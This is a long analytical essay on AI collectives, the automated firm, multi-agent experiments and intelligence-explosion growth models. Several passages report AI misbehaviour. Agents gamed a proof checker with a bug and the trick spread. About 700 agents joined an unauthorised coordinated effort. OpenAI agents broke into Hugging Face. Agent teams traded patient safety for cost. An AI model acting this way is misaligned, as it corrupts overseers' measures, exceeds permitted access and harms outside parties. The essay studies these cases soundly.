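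Tests of small AI teams show how much the type of work matters. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, all with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions at the same time, a team with a coordinator beat a single agent by about 81%. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Messages between agents used up part of the budget, leaving less for thinking about the plan.

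Teams also amplified errors 17-fold compared with a single agent when the agents worked separately and nobody checked their answers, but only about fourfold with a coordinator. These results come from models that developers have since replaced, and from teams far smaller than a million, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between tasks. But they do show that extra copies can make the result worse when the compute is fixed, which the power law does not allow for.

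### Could copies pool what they learn?

The case for large numbers would be stronger if every copy could learn from the experience of all the others. Hinton's method, introduced in section 1, allows this by averaging changes to the weights. Suppose two identical copies have one weight set at 0.500. One copy studies contracts and calculates that raising the weight by 0.020 would reduce its errors. The other studies X-rays and calculates that it should lower the weight by 0.010. The average change is +0.005, so both set the weight to 0.505. They do the same for every other weight, and then each studies something new.

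After many rounds, both copies know about contracts and X-rays, although each has studied only one of them. This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight has the same role in both. People can't learn this way because no two brains have the same connections. They have to put what they know into words, which carry far less information than a list of a trillion adjustments.

Developers already train large models like this, with many groups of chips processing different text and averaging the results. But this method has diminishing returns too. Averaging the changes from a thousand copies has the same effect as having one copy process a thousand times as much text before each change. The direction of each change becomes more accurate, but the changes still have to happen one after another.

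McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues (2018) found in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that the number of rounds needed is roughly the minimum possible number times 1 + *C*/*n*, where *n* is the number of copies and *C* is a critical number that is larger for more complex tasks. If *C* is 1,000, a thousand copies need twice the minimum number of rounds, and a million copies need 1.001 times the minimum. The extra 999,000 copies only almost halve the time. Pooling can spread knowledge to any number of copies, but they don't learn faster in proportion to their number.

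The models people use every day don't normally pool their learning this way. Their weights stay fixed, as section 4 explained, so if a thousand instances find the same software fault one morning, each will have to find it again the next day. Companies instead collect some of the records, choose useful examples and train a later version on them, which replaces the old one everywhere. The lesson reaches every instance, but often months later and only if somebody selected it.

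The delay has practical reasons besides the testing described in section 4. A hospital may not want its records to shape a model that its competitors use. Most conversations also don't reveal whether the model's advice was good, so it is unclear how the weights should change.

A company can update its model much faster when feedback is quick and plentiful. In 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Programmers accept or ignore these suggestions hundreds of millions of times a day, and the company can release a new version and gather the data for the next one in about two hours. But a single edit is a very small task, and the programmer responds within seconds. A copy that manages a building project might wait two years for comparable feedback.

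Copies at work can also share what they learn as text, without any change to the weights, but each copy can read only so much. If a thousand copies each write a 500-word report at the end of the day, reading them all would take about 650,000 tokens, more than Chan and colleagues count as a whole day's research. With a million copies, it would take 650 million. A person or a copy therefore has to decide which reports each copy needs to see.

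## Could many copies act as one entity, and how would it differ from a company?

Universities and other large organisations already cover many fields and outlive their members (section 1), so an AI that did the same might not be new. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes the technologist Ramez Naam making much the same objection as Bach: "we already have greater-than-human intelligences. They're all around us."

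Organisations also gain from AI. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so a company becomes more capable whenever it installs a better model. A collective of AIs would then have to outdo companies whose staff use AI.

One reply is that organisations exceed individuals only in some respects. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, organisations come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, though he reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. A company can run a thousand projects at once, but somebody still has to think of each one. An AI collective is something new only if each AI is cleverer than any employee, a question for section 7, or if its members work together better than employees do.

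### What makes a group one agent

The philosopher Christian List has worked out, partly with Philip Pettit, when a group counts as an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) says the group needs something that works like beliefs about the world, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. Firms, courts and states can all qualify. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as a single agent that seeks profit, and List argues that if they can't explain it otherwise, we have a provisional reason to think the firm is one.

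People who work together do not necessarily form a group agent. Workers on strike may share an intention and achieve something jointly, but List still regards each worker as a separate agent. A group can be an agent even when its members disagree bitterly about its aims, as long as the group as a whole still behaves like one.

A group agent therefore needs common aims, a way to combine its members' information, and consistent decisions. Consistency is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a company should build a factory only if demand will rise and the site is safe, and its three directors vote on each question.

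| | Will demand rise? | Is the site safe? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board accepts both reasons for building and then votes against it, although each director is consistent. Organisations can avoid this by giving one person the final say, or by voting only on the reasons and letting the decision follow from them.

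### What copies have in common

Copies of one model start with the same dispositions, so their owner doesn't have to find recruits who care about the same things. But each copy also gets an aim from its task. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they work toward different prices even though their weights are identical.

A thousand copies could begin on Monday with the same training and the same company files in memory. By Tuesday, one may have learned that a supplier is going bankrupt, and the other 999 won't know unless it tells them.

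The copies will make consistent decisions for as long as they have the same information. If three copies replaced the directors and read the same reports, they would probably vote the same way on every question. The second and third votes would then add very little, because copies tend to make the same mistakes (section 5). If each copy had read a different report, the three could split exactly as the directors did.

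Copying gives a collective a common starting point, which companies spend years trying to create through hiring and training. To keep acting as one agent, the copies still need ways to share new information and settle disagreements, as a company does.

### The automated firm

Patel thinks AIs would be much better than people at this. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, he argues that most people picture future AI as a very clever assistant and overlook the advantages AIs would have as a group. He imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and some 30,000 middle managers. Copies of "AI Sundar" could replace all the managers, review every change to the company's code and conduct every negotiation, all following one strategy.

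A "mega-Sundar" at the centre would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because a single good strategic decision could earn billions.

Genewein and colleagues also expect AI collectives to work well under central direction. People can exchange only a little information at a time, so large organisations usually need many layers of management. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. For example, if each manager can direct ten people, instructions take six steps to reach a million workers. If each step preserves 90% of the important content, 53% of it reaches them. If each manager could direct a thousand, instructions would take two steps and 81% would reach them.

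The leader would also have to take in information from the copies, and no current model could read daily reports from a million of them at once. Copies of the leader would have to divide up the reports and summarise them for one another. Like a company, the collective would then have layers of management, though fewer and faster ones.

Patel hopes models could avoid summaries by exchanging their internal states directly, which he says would mean "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He also mentions a reason to keep using something like words: having to be brief forces a speaker to turn information into insight.

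Patel also claims that AI firms would have no conflict of interest between staff and company, and that they could reproduce. He admits, though, that the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. The ability to reproduce is the clearest difference from existing companies. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, who can't be copied. Rivals can hire a successful company's engineers, but they can't duplicate the whole team with its habits and shared knowledge. An AI firm could copy a team that works well and put the copies on a thousand different projects.

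Patel also accepts Gwern's points that internal planning needs an outside check, which profits and losses provide in a market, and that a firm can lose touch with reality if it grows too large. He is only 25% confident in the whole picture.

Genewein and colleagues are also unsure how much copies could gain from working together. They consider it an open question how well copies of one model can complement each other when given different instructions and information.

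### Kasparov against the World

A chess game from 1999 shows how little a large group achieves without organisation. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played online against a "World Team" that anyone could join. The team had 24 hours to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

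Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that a corporation can't be much better at strategy than its best strategist. He gives the example of *StarCraft*, in which a team of reasonably good players controlling one army will lose to a single very good player.

However, the World Team came much closer to beating Kasparov than its average member could have, and he said later that he often couldn't tell who was winning. Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* recounts that an earlier World Team had lost heavily to another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, and credits the improvement to better coordination. Microsoft had appointed four young advisers, and one of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, spent a lot of time on the team's online forum. She published a tree of moves and replies that combined the forum's best analysis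 with advice from grandmasters, so that people didn't waste time on lines that others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move she recommended.

Most voters contributed little to this. On one turn, 2.4% of voters chose an illegal move. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that only 10 to 20 people formed the core of regular analysts on the forum.

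The team's organisation failed in the closing stages. On move 52, the forum agreed with Krush, but two other advisers recommended a different move, which narrowly won the vote and lost the team valuable time on the board. Two moves later, the team made the mistake that made its position theoretically lost. Krush then received the email with Kasparov's 58th move late, and her reply came too late for Microsoft to post. The team voted for a move that its own analysts knew would lose quickly.

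Copies of one AI would be less likely to ignore one another's analysis out of pride, but they would lack the variety of ideas that Krush had. The game is only rough evidence of how much coordination can raise a group's ability, because Kasparov had advisers and chess programs too, and a day per move gives weaker players time to check their ideas. Miles's limit also applies less to AIs than to people, because a chess program generally plays better with more computing power, while a chess club can't make its best player stronger by recruiting more members.

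### Does ability belong to minds or to civilisations?

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". The claim comes from his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, whose summary is reproduced in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In his view, people can do what they do because of their tools, their culture and one another, and they are currently limited by their environment rather than their brains. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his argument that billions of human brains have come and gone and none of them has designed an intelligence by itself. If Chollet is right, an AI with a better brain than ours would not outdo a civilisation on its own.

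In a passage Patel quotes, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes societies as "collective brains", which differ in inventiveness largely because ideas spread more easily in some than in others. Population also matters. If one person in 100,000 makes a useful improvement each year, an isolated village of 1,000 people will wait a century, on average, for one improvement. A population of 100 million whose members all learn from one another will get a thousand every year. *Limits to Learning* uses Henrich's work to explain how people surpassed genetically very similar primates, and argues that AI researchers have wrongly treated intelligence as a property of individuals.

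Francois Chollet wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion think of intelligence as something "individual" agents have. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see what the word "individual" added. An argument about what AI could achieve can apply to a population of AIs as well as to a single one.

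Chollet's premise may even support the case for AI collectives, since models learn from human writing and can use many of the same tools as people. AIs could also build their own culture. Genewein and colleagues say each generation of AIs might leave behind software, proofs and notes that save the next one work, and that developers can train later models on this material. They think it's plausible that this culture would eventually develop much faster than ours, because AIs could share their experience directly. Patel uses Henrich's theory to make the same prediction, since AI firms could have both enormous populations and nearly perfect copying.

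But the sameness of the copies might hold such a culture back. Chollet's point about the environment also still applies, because AIs would have to test new ideas in the same world as everyone else.

### How AI teams behave so far

In 2026, several experiments tested whether AIs that run on the same model act as one entity. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight programmers). One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

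These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that treated no one unnecessarily would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, which is 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's capability therefore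 doesn't predict how well its copies will preserve its judgement.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which also makes bystanders slow to help in an emergency. Each programmer kept to its own part of the job. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but the explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

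Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently. The results also don't show that teams are less able, because a program that treats fewer patients is cheaper. Shen and colleagues, whose data Srinivasan and colleagues used, found AI organisations more effective than single agents, though less aligned with what their developers intended. But nine copies made a choice that the same model would not have made alone, which is evidence against Patel's idea that a firm of copies would automatically carry out a single vision.

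Copies can also fail because they behave too much alike. If every driver hears that a road may be busy and reacts the same way, that road will be empty. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment, and mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left capacity unused after all receiving the same information. Giving each agent a different number instead of one shared number reduced the waste in two of the models, even though the agents chose each service about as often overall.

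The agents in those experiments at least had similar aims. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines teams in which each agent works for a different person and all the agents need the same limited resource. It compares these teams with a single agent that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 on three of the four kinds of task. The first two results are percentages of the best possible outcome, and the third is the percentage of patients successfully handled.

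| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with better procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent for 4 or 8 people, but not for 16 |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Larger teams had particular trouble with the computing budget. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen members, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only read shared patient notes did better than those that could also send messages.

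The fourth task, placing group orders and bookings, shows how information can reach a group without affecting its decision. One person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but that agent had the message in view at the time in only 47% to 67% of those runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts and made agents read their messages before checking out, the agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the attempts were rerun without that change.

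These teams are a harsh test of Patel's firm, because their members had different users and no common goal. But the results in the table's last column favor the teams, because the researchers designed the new procedures to fix failures they had already seen. Still, the results show that separate agents can outperform a single coordinator when they have the right rules.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written after an inquiry with the evaluation group METR, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined an effort that agents had organised without permission. Unlike the agents in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, they could help themselves by helping one another, because they faced similar tests. The case is therefore good evidence that AIs can cooperate on a large scale,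 but by List's standard this cooperation doesn't make them a single agent, just as going on strike together doesn't make workers a single agent.

Copies don't become one entity just by having the same weights, and for now they need job descriptions and rules much as employees do. Their advantage is that good rules can spread quickly. The clinic teams improved from 71% to 95% because of three added instructions, and anyone running the same agents could adopt those instructions the same day. When a hospital finds a better way to book urgent patients, the staff of every other hospital that wants to use it have to be persuaded and retrained. But the fixes in these experiments differed from task to task, so somebody still has to discover what works for each kind of job before copies can share it.

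## How fast could its abilities grow, and what would slow them?

A company that runs a million copies of an expert AI has an enormous staff, but no copy is better than a human expert. Assumption 5 is that ability keeps rising past the human level. This has already happened in some narrow fields. AlphaZero, the best-known case, passed the human level in less than a day.

### Fast learning in a perfect simulator

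In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned each game by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. Within 24 hours it was better than any human player.

AlphaZero used a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to look ahead and see where they led. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so AlphaZero trained the network to predict what the search would find. The network's better suggestions then improved the next search, and the cycle repeated. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in a similar way, by using more computing on their answers and learning from the best ones.

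This worked so quickly because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. It can play millions of games exactly as they would go on a real board, and it always knows who won. Nobody has a simulator like that for a law firm or a hospital. AlphaZero also never improved its own design. People wrote its learning method, and its skill at chess did not enable it to write a better one. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI systems that can do the research needed to improve learning methods.

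### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual model of such research, which comes from economics. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given computer. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones of section 3) proposed an equation for the growth of technology:

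d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The left side is the increase in *A* per year. *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant for how productive they are, and λ is the exponent from section 5 that allows for duplicated work. β is new and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they improve it by the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks.

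Now suppose that AIs do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the company's computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^λ × *A*^(1−β) = *k* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *k* = δ × *C*^λ, which stays constant if computing power does. Ord calls the exponent *r*, so the rate of progress is *kA*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + λ − β.

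If *r* is 1, *A* grows by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is below 1, *A* keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. *r* is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

If *A* = 1 at the start and *k* = 1 per year, then *r* = 1.5 gives *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)² after *t* years. The table compares this with two lower values of *r*.

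| Years elapsed | *A* if *r* = 0.5 | *A* if *r* = 1 | *A* if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The relative growth rate in the last column is 1/(1 − *t*/2), so it reaches ten times its starting value after 1.8 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation gives an infinite value at two years, which means only that something it leaves out must take over before then.

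### Each cycle takes time

The equation leaves out the time it takes to build a new AI. It treats progress as continuous, as if every idea immediately made the researchers better, but a new AI can't work on its successor until it is finished. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a limited amount, so *A* can't become infinite by then, however large the improvements are.

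Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years and that AIs take over designing them. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total.

But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed will have doubled only five times after four years, a 32-fold gain. From then on it grows 16-fold a year. A minimum doubling time therefore keeps speed from becoming infinite, but still lets it grow far faster than computers have ever improved.

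Ord notes that the length of a cycle of improvement varies widely. Replacing the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, better training methods take months, and a change to the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of what makes an AI better, so on their own they would probably soon stop producing gains. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the cycles get shorter, continue at a high but steady percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off as *A* approaches a ceiling. Even if AI only made research a steady ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

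### More researchers or better ones

Ord's other correction is that doubling *A* in the derivation doubles the number of AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He therefore says the usual model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as a lower limit on what might happen, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

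Assumption 5 depends on that second kind of progress. A labour explosion would give a company many more copies of an expert, but they would duplicate effort and share mistakes, as section 5 describes. The explosion could still support the stronger claim through assumption 4.

Chan and colleagues try to cover both kinds of progress with one equation. They assume that when software improvements make AIs more capable, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, though they admit this is questionable. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers would match one who is twice as capable, or even what "twice as capable" means.

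### How much AI research do AIs already do?

The equation assumes that AIs do all the research. They don't yet, but their share is rising quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AIs with only high-level human supervision did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August.

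OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar change, with the company's researchers getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work by mid-August. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. However, people still decide which ideas to pursue, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

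The amount of code being written overstates how much research has sped up. METR (2026) suggests several reasons, including that AIs write longer programs than people do and that much of the extra code is worth little. Suppose a researcher used to write 100 lines a day, and an AI now adds 2,000 lines, each worth 5% as much as one of the researcher's own. The researcher now produces 21 times as much code, with twice the total value.

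Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because progress also depends on computing power. METR cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model had sped up the company's overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. METR guesses that overall progress would double if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress would take a productivity increase of about 5 times. A model by the AI Futures Project gives about 8, and Anthropic's own estimate implies about 40. These groups don't all measure productivity in the same way, but the wide range shows that the link between researcher productivity and overall progress is poorly understood.

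AI's skill at research tasks is easier to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends to predict that by mid-2028 AIs will be able to complete research projects that last months, though they call this prediction tentative.

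### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half?

Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen after full automation. Their paper, which appeared in September 2026, has more than 20 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

They call *r* the "returns to research effort" and define it as λ divided by β. Ord defines it differently, but both versions are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The values come from Ho and Whitfill's work on three branches of AI research (section 5), which gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Both definitions give an *r* of about 1.39 for these averages because β is close to 1.

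With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates for training efficiency suggest, nine doublings take about 17 months. After that, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

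The same calculation makes *A* infinite after about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes just before the equation must fail. The ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. The result depends heavily on the difference between λ and β. If that difference were 0.1 instead of 0.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about five years. If β were larger than λ, progress would slow down.

The data can't rule that out. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three branches are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of these include values below 1. The growth in computing power mentioned in section 5 probably also makes *r* look higher than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, and including them could raise *r*.

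Another problem is that the estimates measure how much computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, while the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on how much computing it takes to run each one. Nobody knows whether research reduces both amounts equally. The estimates are a good reason to take rapid acceleration seriously, but they are too uncertain to predict when it would happen.

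### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on this comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding to argue that self-improving AI would also slow down. He adds that replacing human researchers with AIs won't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

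He is right about that, but the growth equation already includes it as β, and Moore's law gives a surprisingly low value. Doubling every two years for 43 years improves chips about three million-fold. If λ is 1 and an 18-fold increase in effort was enough to sustain that pace, β is about 0.19. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more researchers, progress would have accelerated.

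This calculation is too favourable to AI because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people. Other fields also look much worse. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI research specifically, as Ho and Whitfill tried to do.

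Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could also run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, while people take years to train. That increase would make up for four decades of new ideas getting harder to find in the chip industry, though the company would need to keep adding researchers as ideas got harder still to find.

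### Experiments need computing power

If AI researchers have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments, progress may hit a limit. Forethought's figure of about 30-fold (section 5) depended on how well researchers can substitute for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Developers already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, though some ideas only work well at large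 scale.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the case where computing accounts for about two-thirds of the input to research. If computing stays fixed, only the remaining third can grow, which cuts *r* by about two-thirds. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down. So the same data can imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much computing matters. Ho and Whitfill propose settling this with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

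### Data and feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can write their own training text, but Genewein and colleagues note that repeatedly training on unselected output can make them worse. It helps to have a way to pick out the good answers, as AlphaZero had in the wins and losses of its games.

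AI research is fairly well suited to this because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. That makes data a smaller obstacle here than in fields where feedback is slow, such as medicine (section 2).

The feedback also has to measure the right thing. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If agents in a real research programme could cheat their score, it could keep rising after they stopped improving. The risk grows as AIs surpass human experts, because people can then no longer check the work directly.

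### Tasks that AIs can't do yet

Thorstad expects bottlenecks to slow self-improving AI, since a few steps that can't be sped up limit the whole process, as in section 5. If the 26% of Anthropic's research that needs only high-level supervision took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If that share were 90%, research would be at most ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be at most a hundred times as fast, so automation makes its largest difference when little work is left to automate.

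OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. High-level planning may be one of these tasks, because it accounts for very little of what the company's agents produce. Chan and colleagues cite an economic model by Davidson and colleagues in which an explosion can still happen if hardware and software research are both automated fast enough. But Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much these would slow progress.

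### Long training runs and deliberate pauses

The largest training runs can take three months or more, so 17 months leaves room for fewer than six in a row. For Chan and colleagues' projection to come true, each new model would have to bring several doublings, or developers would have to make much of their progress between training runs. They can already improve a finished model with further training or better tools, and more efficient methods should shorten the runs. Nobody has shown how much either approach can achieve. Ord's argument depends on this cycle time, and he suggests requiring leading developers to report it.

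Developers can also decide to slow down. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power used by Astra's experiments fell 59% in a week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

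### Thorstad's critique and the replies

Thorstad's main complaint is that supporters of an intelligence explosion haven't met the burden of proof for their claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had.

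Thorstad thinks the philosophical arguments are far too weak to support such a prediction. Chalmers, for example, argued that a small increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing could design a computer, while an average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

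This is a good answer to Chalmers. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are better evidence than one anecdote, but they have a similar weakness because they come from a period when people did the research. Ord also accepts that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating.

Thorstad's argument about measurement is less convincing. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear improvements in areas such as chess and weather prediction. If intelligence improves the same way, computing would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

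But the result for chess depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about 78% a year. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so the chess record doesn't settle the question.

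In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to critics such as Thorstad. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with data on machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AIs can do in ways that matter for safety.

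Thorstad complains about such replies in a 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, saying that people fall back on weaker versions of their claims when challenged. That is a fair criticism of anyone who argues for the weak version and then draws conclusions that need the strong one. Assumption 5, however, requires only that growth continue well past the human level, whether getting there takes 20 months or 20 years of steady progress.

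### Could AIs form new concepts?

Faster research would not take AI far past human experts if AI couldn't learn some part of expertise. Genewein and colleagues call one such possible limit the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because that takes someone who experiences the physical world and can connect it to symbols. Models trained on human writing learn concepts that people have already formed, such as force and cause. If he is right, models might combine these concepts faster than any person could but never add a basic new one.

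Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it highly unlikely that the model could work out general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1680 could have done it either. It took many people more than two centuries, with instruments that did not exist in 1680. A fairer test would be to give the model only text from before 1905 and see whether it could arrive at special relativity, which Einstein published that year.

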